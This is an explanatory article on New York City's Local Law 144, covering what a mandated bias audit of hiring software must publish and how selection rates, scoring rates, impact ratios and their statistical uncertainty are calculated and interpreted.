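# Publishing independent AI audit reports: selection rates, impact ratios and what a compelled disclosure should contain

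## What is a mandated bias audit, and what does New York City require?

A bias audit is an outside auditor's comparison of a tool's results across demographic groups. The tools are mostly hiring software that scores résumés, rates skills or ranks applicants, and they can favour one group over another without anyone intending it. A few laws require organisations that use such software to commission an audit and publish the result. Under these laws, an organisation may not use the tool without an audit.

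The fullest record of such audits comes from New York City. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers hiring and promotion. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its type in the country. The Council passed it on November 10, 2021, the Mayor returned it unsigned, and it took effect on January 1, 2023. The city agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (the Department, or DCWP), was then still writing the rule that gives the law most of its content. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

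The rule matters more than usual because the statute says so little about what an audit must contain. The statute defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes testing for disparate impact, but it gives no formula, measure or list of figures. Mayuga (2025), the Department's commissioner at the time, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the bias audit had been a "novel and, at the time, undefined concept", and that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination. The Department issued drafts in September and December 2022 and held a public hearing on each before adopting the final rule in April 2023. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, the final version was the first to require auditors to count people whose sex or race was not recorded, and the first to make clear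 that employers must publish the number of applicants in each group, figures on which readers now depend.

### Who does what

The deployer, which in New York is an employer or an employment agency, uses the tool on people. The vendor builds or sells the tool, the auditor calculates the results for each group, and the Department, as regulator, writes the rule and takes complaints. The applicant is the person the tool assesses. Under the rule, someone becomes a "candidate for employment" only by applying for a specific position in the format the employer asks for, which limits the law's reach.

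The deployer is legally responsible for having the audit done. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the vendor is not responsible for a bias audit of its own tool, although it may hire an independent auditor and coordinate the data. In one example in the rule, an employer that wants to screen résumés asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor passes data from several of its customers to an auditor. The employer that posts the result may never have dealt with the auditor, but the employer pays the fine if the audit is missing.

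Vendors also test their own products, but such a test, even a careful one, does not count as a mandated audit. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides for the audit industry, rules out audits by any business that uses or develops the tool. The auditor must have no involvement in the tool and no job with, or financial stake in, the vendor or the deployer. A vendor testing its own product also chooses the groups, the measure and the data, and Local Law 144 does not require it to publish the results. In a mandated audit, the regulator has already set the groups and the measure, and a deployer that wants to use the tool must post the figures, though the data still come largely from the vendor or the deployer.

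### Adverse impact and the impact ratio

Adverse impact is a substantially lower success rate for a protected group, whatever the intent. The statute's term for this is "disparate impact." An employer can cause it with a practice that looks neutral, so an audit compares outcomes and does not look for motives.

Two quantities do most of the work. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward or places in a given class. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), illustrate both with a job for which 100 men and 100 women apply:

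| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50/100 = 0.5 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40/100 = 0.4 | 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8. If 39 of them had advanced instead of 40, it would have been 0.78, below the threshold. The Commission has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues note, and it is not the legal standard for discrimination.

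An impact ratio only compares selection rates. If a tool advanced 5 of 100 men and 4 of 100 women, the ratio would be 0.8, but one more or one fewer woman would change it to 1.0 or 0.6. Readers therefore need the counts and rates as well as the ratio. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers, since a lottery with enough applicants would produce a ratio near 1 for every group.

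Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the choice to someone else, so they have no selection rate. For these tools, the Department substituted the scoring rate, the share of a group's applicants who score above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is then calculated the same way.

### Which tools and which decisions fall under the law

The law applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). The statute defines an AEDT as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that issues a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Exceptions include spam filters, firewalls, calculators, spreadsheets and databases, as long as they don't substantially assist or replace such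 decisions.

The Department then had to define these phrases. Its rule on technique requires that the software generate a prediction or classification and that a computer identify, at least in part, the inputs and the importance of each. This excludes a points system in which a recruiter picked every criterion and weight by hand, as well as software that only transcribes interviews or converts résumés from one format to another.

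DCWP recognises three ways a tool can "substantially assist or replace" a decision. The slides for auditors illustrate each with résumé-screening software.

- The employer relies solely on the tool's output. The software alone determines who gets an interview.
- The employer weighs the output more heavily than any other criterion. Human reviewers and the software both score the applicants, and the software's score counts for more.
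- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that came from other factors, human judgement included. People choose ten applicants to interview, and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

The middle test gives employers the most leeway. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent and two human scores 30 percent each, the tool is an AEDT. If the employer weights all three equally, the tool is no longer an AEDT, because its output doesn't outweigh the other criteria, though it may still lead to many rejections. The software and the scores it gives men and women are the same in both cases.

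The weights are also private, so an outsider who finds no audit on a company's careers page cannot tell whether the company broke the law or was never covered by it. Wright and colleagues, in an earlier search for audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues summarise, called this "null compliance". The breadth of the definition was contested from the start. Groves and colleagues, whom Gerchick and colleagues also cite, studied the public comments and traced the definition's final form partly to industry lobbying. The Department changed the definition of an AEDT in its December 2022 draft "to ensure greater focus", but then widened the list of techniques in the final text.

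An employment decision includes screening at any stage, so an employer that uses a tool only to decide whom to interview still needs an audit. An employer does not need an audit to use software to scan a bank of résumés or choose whom to invite to apply, because those people are not yet candidates for a specific position. The law does not cover people the software passes over at this point, though the result for them may be much the same as a rejection.

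The audit and notice requirements have different geographic limits. The audit requirement applies when the job is based at least part of the time at an office in the city, or when the job is fully remote and the office associated with it is in the city. It also applies to employment agencies located in the city. The notice requirement covers only applicants who live in the city. If a New Jersey resident applies for an office job in Manhattan, the tool should therefore have had a bias audit, but the applicant has no right to a notice that the employer is using it. For remote jobs at companies with offices both inside and outside the city, the slides refer only to a "fact specific analysis".

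### What the auditor has to calculate

An employer may not use an AEDT if its most recent audit is more than a year old. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and the intersections of the two, using the categories from the federal EEO-1 form, on which employers report the make-up of their workforce. There are two categories for sex (male and female) and seven for race or ethnicity (Asian, White, Hispanic or Latino, Native American or Alaska Native, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and a category for people of more than one race), which give fourteen intersections. A full audit of a simple selection tool therefore produces 23 selection rates and 23 impact ratios. If a tool sorts people into several classes, such as leadership styles, the auditor must repeat the calculation for each class.

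Intersectional categories can reveal disparities that separate comparisons by sex and race miss. Suppose that 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool advances 60 White men, 40 White women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. Men and women each advance at 50 percent, as do White and Black applicants, so every ratio in the first two tables is 1. In the third table, White women and Black men each have an impact ratio of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67.

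Local Law 144 requires no figures on other protected characteristics, including age, disability and pregnancy, all familiar grounds of discrimination in hiring. The rule also lets the auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. These are minimum requirements, and DCWP reminds auditors in its FAQ that they may explain more, though nothing obliges them to.

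### What section 5-303 makes public

The statute asks an employer to publish "a summary of the results" and one date. Section 5-303 of the rule turns this into a list. Before using an AEDT, an employer or employment agency must post the following on the employment section of its website "in a clear and conspicuous manner":

- the date of the most recent bias audit;
- a summary of the results, which has to include
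  - the source of the data and an explanation of them,
  - the number of people the tool assessed who fall within an unknown category,
  - the number of applicants or candidates in every category,
  - the selection rate or scoring rate of every category, and
  - the impact ratio of every category;
- the distribution date, meaning the date on which the employer began using the tool.

An employer can meet the publication requirement by linking to another website, if the link is clearly identified as leading to the bias audit results. The employer must keep the summary and the distribution date posted for at least six months after it last uses the tool for an employment decision.

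Other parts of the rule require two more items in the summary, but only when the auditor has used an exception. If the auditor leaves out the impact ratio for a category that makes up less than 2 percent of the audit data, the summary must give the auditor's justification, the number of applicants in that category, and their selection or scoring rate. If the auditor has used test data, meaning any data that do not come from real use of the tool, the summary must explain why and describe how the data were generated and obtained.

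The list omits the auditor's name, the tool's name and version, the job applicants sought, and the cut-off score that separated success from failure. The duty to publish covers only a summary, so the audit report itself can stay private, and employers do not have to send even the summary to the Department. A posting can therefore comply fully with section 5-303 and still leave a rejected applicant unsure whether the figures concern the job they applied for.

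Besides publishing the audit results, employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. They must tell applicants that the tool will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. They must also make available the type and source of the data the tool collects and their policy on keeping it. Under the statute, the notice has to "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation". The Department's rule requires employers to include instructions for making this request, but does not require them to provide an alternative process.

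### No passing mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit shows a severe disparity may post the figures and keep using the tool. DCWP says in its FAQ that the law itself does not require employers to act on the results of a bias audit. In the rule's own worked example, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, far below four-fifths, on an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Nothing in the text suggests that the employer would have to do more than publish the table.

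City, state and federal laws against hiring discrimination also apply, and Local Law 144 expressly leaves candidates free to sue. Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update January 2026* (2026) explains that a recent amendment to the New York State Human Rights Law now explicitly prohibits neutral employment practices that have a discriminatory impact, regardless of intent. Employers have a defence if the practice is consistent with business necessity and no less discriminatory practice would serve. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* discusses that standard alongside the Department's assurance that employers need not act on an audit. The two are in tension but compatible, because a ratio of 0.33 on a careers page does not breach Local Law 144 but might still help a claimant under the state statute.

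Because Local Law 144 sets no passing mark, an audit can change an employer's conduct only if someone reads the figures and can use them, whether that is an applicant, a lawyer, a journalist or the employer's own managers. The law therefore depends more on good publication than a law with a passing mark would, since a regulator holding the results could enforce that mark even if they were poorly published.

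### Penalties and the current text

The statute caps the civil penalty at $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day, and sets a range of $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Within those limits, the *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* in the Rules of the City of New York sets penalties of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 from the third onwards. The first two amounts are higher if the employer defaults. A violation counts as a second or third only if it falls within two years of the previous one.

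These are small sums for a large employer, but they can accumulate. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid audit or a posted summary is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give a notice. At the statutory maximum, thirty days of use with one charge a day would come to $500 plus 29 times $1,500, or $44,000. The penalties are always for omissions. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP's public page about the law, lists three grounds for complaint: a missing audit, a missing summary and a missing notice. Complaints about discrimination itself go to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

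Enforcement has been weak so far. The State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). But WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the Department will be more aggressive under a new commissioner.

The 2023 rules still apply. The city's official rulemaking page, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, lists the version that took effect on July 5, 2023 as the adopted one. The Council has since passed another law on these tools, but it did not change the audit requirement. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) uses Local Law 144's definition of an AEDT only to order a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

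### The main study of the published audits

Employers post their summaries on their own websites and the Department keeps no public collection, so researchers have to search for them. Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the University of Pennsylvania, Stanford and Harvard, tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They presented their study in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

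The search took hundreds of hours. The team went through careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites, compared their findings with other researchers' lists, and ran periodic keyword searches. One audit on an auditor's website often led to several more, a method they call "snowball searching". They also had to save what they found, because employers and auditors were overwriting old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team had preserved it properly, so they dropped it from the data.

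Six researchers then put the results into a common format in which each row holds one result for one group, along with the deployer, the auditor, the year and other details. They extracted some of the tables with software and copied or typed in the rest, then checked every entry by hand against the original. When a published table contradicted itself, for instance when the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants, they recorded the figures as published and noted the problem.

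The collection contains 44 audit reports and 116 audits. A report is what an organisation posts for one combination of deployer, vendor, auditor and year. An audit is the set of results for a particular tool and position, and a report contains between two and three audits on average. The distinction affects every percentage in the study, because counting audits instead of reports gives more weight to postings that cover many jobs. The 44 reports were posted by 31 organisations and involve 22 vendors and 11 auditors. Some vendors posted audits themselves, so they are also counted among the 31 organisations.

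This is close to a census of what a determined outsider could find, but it is not a representative sample of the tools in use. It omits employers who decided that their software was not an AEDT and those who ignored the law. An audit bad enough to make an employer abandon a tool before using it would also be missing, since the duty to publish arises only with use. The team found no audit that dealt solely with promotion, so the findings concern hiring. The ACLU is an advocacy organisation with views on how such laws should look, which readers may want to consider when weighing the study's recommendations. The team has published both the dataset and the code, so anyone can check the counts.

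## How are selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios calculated?

An auditor divides twice: once to get a rate for each group, and once to compare that rate with the highest one. DCWP works through both steps in its final rule, using an imaginary résumé screener. These are the rule's figures for race and ethnicity:

| Group | Advanced | Applied | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
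| White | 412 | 797 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 204 | 408 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 302 | 616 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Two or more races | 96 | 213 | 45% | 0.87 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 18 | 41 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 52 | 119 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black or African American | 170 | 390 | 44% | 0.84 |

The tool advanced 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6 percent, and 412 of 797 White applicants, or 51.7 percent. White applicants have the highest rate, so they are the comparator group and have an impact ratio of 1. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.436/0.517, or 0.84. At the White rate, the tool would have advanced about 202 Black applicants, 32 more than it did.

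Three groups in the table have a rate that rounds to 44 percent, but their ratios differ slightly because the rule's figures come from dividing the unrounded rates and then rounding. Dividing the rounded percentages would give 0.85 for all three. The difference doesn't matter here, but if a ratio were close to 0.8, it could move a group across that threshold.

The Hispanic row of the race table has a bigger problem, because its counts don't match the rule's table for sex and race combined. The combined table lists 205 Hispanic men, of whom 90 advanced, and 190 Hispanic women, of whom 82 advanced. That makes 172 of 395, but the race table has 204 of 408. People of unknown sex can't explain the difference, since 13 extra applicants can't produce 32 extra selections. With 172 of 395, the Hispanic selection rate would be 43.5 percent and the impact ratio would be 0.84 instead of 0.97. Readers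 can see the mistake only because the tables give counts as well as ratios.

The selection rate also depends on whose decision is counted. The rule counts people "selected to move forward in the hiring process", and its short example counts Hispanic women who get an interview "after use of an AEDT". If a recruiter overrides some of the tool's recommendations, a rate based on interviews measures the combined result of the tool and the recruiter, while a rate based on recommendations measures the tool alone.

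### Why there are three tables

The tables for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined each have their own comparator. In the résumé example, the comparators are men for sex, White applicants for race, and White men for the intersections. The rate is 48.0 percent for men and 47.0 percent for women, which gives a ratio of 0.98, the lowest in the sex table. The lowest ratio in the race table is 0.84. In the intersectional table it is 0.79, for Native American women, but only 17 of them applied, and one more success would have raised it to 0.90.

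The rule's scoring example has a wider spread. Women have a ratio of 0.82 and Asian applicants 0.65, but Asian women have 0.33, which is lower than a reader would expect from either of the simpler tables.

Some of this drop follows from how the ratios are calculated. The rate for any race is a weighted average of the rates for its men and its women, so the highest intersectional rate is at least as high as the highest rate for a race, and the lowest is at least as low. If all three tables cover the same people, the lowest intersectional ratio therefore cannot be higher than the lowest ratio in the other two. Rates for smaller groups also vary more by chance. A low intersectional ratio deserves attention, but it is weaker evidence than the same ratio for all women or all Asian applicants.

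Federal practice doesn't require this third table. *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144*, written by auditors for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes intersectional analysis as a step beyond what the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) does.

The categories are still federal, because the Department's rule defines a "category" as one that employers must report on the EEO-1 form. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the form, and in December it voted 2-1 to end the data collection, according to Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. Read literally, the New York definition could end up referring to an obligation that no longer exists. The Department could fix this by writing the categories into its own rule.

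### Tools that give scores

A tool that only scores applicants has no selection rate, so the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. In the rule's example, a tool scores 168 people for "culture fit", and 54.3 percent of the men and 44.7 percent of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is therefore 0.82.

If no scores are tied, half of any sample scores above the median, so this method treats every tool as if it advanced half the applicants. Ties can change that share. Suppose a tool rates people from one to five, and 30 percent get a four or five, 40 percent get a three, and the rest get a one or two. The median is three, so only 30 percent score above it. An auditor who also counted people at the median would get 70 percent, and probably different impact ratios.

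The Department's first draft compared average scores instead. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics*, tested both versions and found that comparing averages almost never signalled a problem, even in clearly biased cases. Adding 100 points to every score would also push the ratio of averages towards 1 without changing anyone's rank. The median-based version avoids this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

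But employers rarely advance exactly half of their applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million real applications that went through pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants with online games. The average position drew 2,404 applications, and the vendor's standard cut-off recommended 58 percent of applicants for the average position. Some clients split the recommended group into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others used five tiers. An employer that interviews only the top tier is using a much stricter cut-off than the median.

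### What a stricter cut-off does to the ratio

Take two groups of equal size whose scores follow normal curves with the same spread, with the averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. This is a small difference, and the two curves overlap almost entirely. The ratio depends heavily on where the employer draws the line:

| Share of all applicants who advance | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
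|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 0.96 |
| Top 50% (the median) | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| Top 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| Top 5% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.66 |

The tool and the applicants are the same in every row. A small shift in the average makes a larger proportional difference at the top because a normal curve thins out faster further from its centre. An audit at the median would report a ratio of 0.85, which is above four-fifths, even though an employer that interviews the top tenth would have a ratio of 0.70.

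With a cut-off at the median score, the impact ratio falls below 0.8 once two groups' average scores differ by about 0.28 standard deviations. If only the top tenth are selected, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations is enough.

Filippi and colleagues also constructed cases in which the median-based ratio misses a disparity. In one, both groups have an average and median score of 50, so the ratio is exactly 1, but one group's scores cluster near the middle while the other's are spread out. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, a cut-off of 65 would admit 0.6 percent of the clustered group and 14 percent of the spread-out group, a ratio of about 0.04. With a low cut-off, the spread-out group would have the lower selection rate instead.

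These are invented distributions, so the paper's test on real data carries more weight. A recruitment company had trained ten models that scored people from 0 to 100, and it used 50 as its cut-off. The researchers had sex and ethnicity for 77,460 candidates. They compared the ratios at the median with those at the real cut-off, for sex and ethnicity separately, which gave 20 comparisons. In 16, the two methods agreed on whether any group was below 0.8. The other four all concerned ethnicity:

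| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | Black | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Predictor 2 | Asian | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Predictor 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Predictor 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.88 | 0.78 |

In three of these cases, the ratio was below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median, though for predictor 1 the difference is trivial. The reverse happened for predictor 2, where the ratio was just under 0.8 at the median and 0.91 at the real cut-off. The median was therefore a fair guide for this company overall, but badly wrong in a few cases. The researchers had expected little difference because a cut-off of 50 lies in the middle of the scale. An employer that takes only the top few percent should expect larger errors.

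### Alternatives to the median

Filippi and colleagues start from a curve. For every possible share of rejected applicants, from none to all, they calculate the impact ratio that would result. The Department's measure is the single point on this curve where half are rejected. They then propose two ways to condense the whole curve into one number:

- AucDI, the area under the curve, is the average ratio across all cut-offs.
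- PfDI is the proportion of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. It is the probability that an employer who picked a cut-off at random would satisfy the four-fifths rule.

Both can give more weight to likely cut-offs, although the paper weights them all equally.

PfDI and AucDI can disagree, so an auditor free to choose between them could determine the result. In the example with normal curves, the ratio drops below 0.8 whenever the employer advances fewer than about 32 percent of applicants. PfDI is therefore 0.68, below the researchers' provisional threshold of 0.8 for both measures. AucDI is about 0.84 and passes, because lenient cut-offs, where almost everyone advances and the ratio is close to 1, pull the average up.

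The researchers acknowledge that PfDI tends to give extreme values and that no one has established a passing figure for either measure. They recommend computing several measures together. If the employer's cut-off is known, they say the auditor should treat the tool as one that selects people and calculate the ratio at that cut-off. The researchers worked at Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits, so they had a commercial interest in the rules, but anyone can check the mathematics.

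The ratio at the real cut-off seems the better figure for a single employer. A vendor's audit may serve many employers with different cut-offs, so the whole curve, or a table of ratios at several cut-offs, would be more useful there than any average. Gerchick and colleagues likewise call the median "unrealistic" and recommend measuring disparities at all points in the distribution of scores. Some published audits of tools from the vendor HireVue already report ratios at two cut-offs, with one set comparing the top tier with the rest and another comparing the top two tiers with the bottom.

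### Which group is the comparator?

An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the denominator is the highest group's rate. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 percent of the 116 audits they collected. Those audits divided by the rate of a group other than the highest-rated one.

Most of these audits came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, and covered HireVue tools at four employers: JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI's reports describe a way of aggregating results that sometimes produced a different comparator. The only other case, an audit posted by ZoomInfo, appears to have used the highest-rated group among those making up more than 2 percent of the data. The 54 percent therefore reflects a few organisations that posted many audits, and is weak evidence of how auditors in general read the rule.

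The ZoomInfo approach responds to a real problem, which is that a very small group with a high selection rate can make a tool look bad for nearly everyone else. Suppose 500 White people apply and 250 advance, 490 Black people apply and 220 advance, and 10 Native Hawaiians apply and 8 advance. With Native Hawaiians as the comparator, the impact ratio is 0.63 for White applicants and 0.56 for Black applicants. With White applicants as the comparator, it is 0.90 for Black applicants and 1.6 for Native Hawaiians. Under the rule, an auditor may leave groups under 2 percent out of the impact ratio calculations, but it is unclear whether such a group can still be the comparator.

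Dividing by any rate other than the highest makes the other groups' impact ratios larger. If the highest ratio in a table is 1.25 and another group has 0.95, dividing by the highest rate would lower the 0.95 to 0.76. A reader who has the selection rates can redo the division.

### What the published ratios look like

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each audit's breakdowns separately, treating a tool's results by sex and its results by race as two sets. Of these sets, 23 percent contained a ratio below 0.8, and none of those was a breakdown by sex alone. In 41 percent of the low results, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of the White rate. In the other 59 percent, there was no clear pattern in who did better or worse.

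An earlier search by Wright and colleagues can be consistent with this, even though 96 percent of the 386 ratios they gathered from 13 reports were above 0.8. That percentage counts individual ratios, not audits. If 4 percent of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, an audit with the full set of 23 would contain at least one low ratio 61 percent of the time. Most ratios can therefore pass even when most audits contain a failure, and a vendor and its critic could each quote the figure that suits them.

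The 53 percent is not a rate of discrimination, because some of the low ratios involve very few people and the calculation does not test for statistical significance. The figure may also be too low, since unusual comparators raise the other ratios and many applicants' race or sex is missing.

The 0.8 threshold has lost federal support. In a June opinion, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to withdraw its disparate impact guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would not change the calculation in New York, because New York's rule contains its own formula and never adopted 0.8 as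 a threshold. However, readers would have less official guidance on how to interpret the ratio.

### When being selected is bad

With most tools, a higher selection rate benefits the group, but applicants do not want to be "selected" by two tools from HackerRank, which tests programmers. One detects plagiarism and the other analyses images. Gerchick and colleagues therefore left both out of their analysis of ratios.

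Suppose a plagiarism detector flags 10 percent of women and 5 percent of men. Women have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 1 and men's is 0.5. The detector flags women twice as often, but a reader who expects a low ratio to mean disadvantage would conclude that it disadvantages men.

Impact ratios based on clearance rates can hide large differences in how often a tool flags each group. If a tool flags 10 percent of women and 5 percent of men for cheating, it clears 90 percent of women and 95 percent of men, which gives women a ratio of 0.95 even though they are flagged twice as often. When a tool flags no more than 20 percent of any group, every group's clearance rate is at least 80 percent, so no ratio can fall below 0.8. For rare and serious outcomes such as an accusation of cheating, the flag rates are more informative, provided the audit makes clear that a high rate is bad.

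Tools that sort people into types raise a similar difficulty. The rule's example is leadership styles, and whether a given classification helps an applicant depends on which style the employer wants.

### What the ratio does not measure

The impact ratio is easy to calculate because it requires only each person's group and result, not a record of who was qualified. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, point out that a tool can have equal ratios without judging qualifications accurately. They work at Eticas, an auditing firm that sells broader audits, but a small example supports their point.

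Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 in each group could do the job well. The tool advances 50 from each group, so the impact ratio is 1 and the bias audit would show no disparity. But 45 of those who advance from Group A are qualified, compared with only 25 from Group B. The tool has therefore rejected 5 of the 50 qualified people in Group A and 25 of the 50 in Group B, where it did no better than random selection.

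The equal opportunity difference is the gap between these success rates for qualified people, here 90 percent versus 50 percent. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports it alongside the impact ratio, using two standard research datasets, one on incomes and one on criminal defendants, that record each person's outcome. Employers seldom have comparable data because they don't learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

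Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, suggests a way round this in HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026). An employer could occasionally advance a small random sample of the people the tool would have rejected and see how they perform. If they perform as well as the people the tool selected, the tool is rejecting people without good reason. The employer would also have to link its screening records to its performance records, which Bana says most organisations keep apart.

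The vendor pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of a client's current employees in a role from random profiles in its database. A high score therefore means that someone plays the games much as the current staff do, not necessarily that they would do the job well. Bommasani and colleagues calculated impact ratios for the resulting recommendations, but state that their work does not measure whether the games are valid predictors.

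Mondaq explains that federal guidelines have traditionally required an employer whose selection procedure had an adverse impact to carry out a validation study showing that the procedure was related to the job. Local Law 144 does not require such a study when an impact ratio is low.

Readers also cannot tell from the ratio whether another tool would do less harm. This matters under the state law that gives employers a defence only if no less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. For example, among the recruitment company's ten models, the ratio for Black candidates at the company's own cut-off was 0.70 under predictor 3, 0.83 under predictor 5 and 1.00 under predictor 2. An employer would find it hard to defend using predictor 3 if the three were interchangeable and equally accurate, but would have an argument if predictor 3 were much better than the others at identifying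 good workers. A bias audit under Local Law 144 need not include the accuracy of the chosen tool or any results for the tools the employer rejected.

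## How much uncertainty do small groups and missing data add?

The rule lets an auditor publish an impact ratio without saying how reliable it is. If a group is small, reversing a few close decisions would change its ratio a great deal. If many applicants' race or sex is unknown, the ratio describes only those who answered the question. Collecting more data makes the ratios for small groups more reliable, but it doesn't fix the problem of missing answers.

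### Could the difference be chance?

The usual check is the pooled two-sample z-test. It starts from the assumption that the tool treats two groups alike and measures how surprising the observed gap would then be. If one group has n₁ applicants and selection rate p₁, and the comparator has n₂ applicants and selection rate p₂, then

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p is the pooled rate, the number of people selected from the two groups divided by the number who applied. The denominator is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time.

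In DCWP's résumé example, the tool advanced 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants. Those rates are 0.436 and 0.517, a gap of 0.081. The pooled rate is 582/1,187, or 0.490, which gives a standard error of 0.031 and a z of 2.6. A tool that treated the two groups alike would produce a gap at least this wide about 9 times in 1,000.

The same example has 17 Native American women, of whom 7 advanced, and 412 White men, of whom 215 advanced. The gap is wider, at 0.110, but the standard error is 0.124, so z is only 0.9. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 37 percent of the time.

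| | Black v. White applicants | Native American women v. White men |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Four-fifths rule | Passes | Fails |
| z | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.74 to 0.96 | 0.44 to 1.40 |

The two checks conflict in both columns. One comparison passes the four-fifths rule even though its gap is hard to attribute to chance, and the other fails the rule even though its gap could easily be due to chance.

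The 95 percent confidence intervals in the last row are often the most useful figures to a reader. The method used to calculate them captures the true ratio in 95 out of 100 repeated samples. They are calculated on a logarithmic scale, which is standard for ratios. For Black applicants, the interval excludes 1, so there is good evidence of some disparity, but it includes 0.8, so the underlying ratio could pass or fail the four-fifths rule. For Native American women, the data are compatible with either a severe disadvantage or a large advantage.

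Even when an audit counts everyone who applied, its figures are uncertain because who applies is partly a matter of chance. An employer with the same tool and the same kind of applicants would get somewhat different figures next year, and the interval shows roughly how different.

### Why US guidance looks at both

The four-fifths rule measures the size of a disparity, and the z-test measures how easily chance could explain it. Neither works well alone. Suppose a vendor combines data on a million applicants, half men and half women, and the tool advances 50 percent of the men and 49.5 percent of the women. The ratio is 0.99, which few people would call a serious disparity, but z is 5. With 100 men and 100 women, and rates of 50 and 40 percent, the ratio is 0.80 and z is only 1.4.

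At those last rates, each group would need about 190 people before the gap became significant. If the tool advanced 5 percent of men and 4 percent of women, the ratio would still be 0.80, but each group would need about 3,300 people. Audits therefore need far more data when a tool is very selective.

The federal Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, allow for both kinds of error. Under section 1607.4, a difference too small to break the four-fifths rule may still be adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and practically. A larger difference may not be adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with section 1607.4, but it adopted only the comparison of rates. New York auditors do not have to run a significance test or publish an interval.

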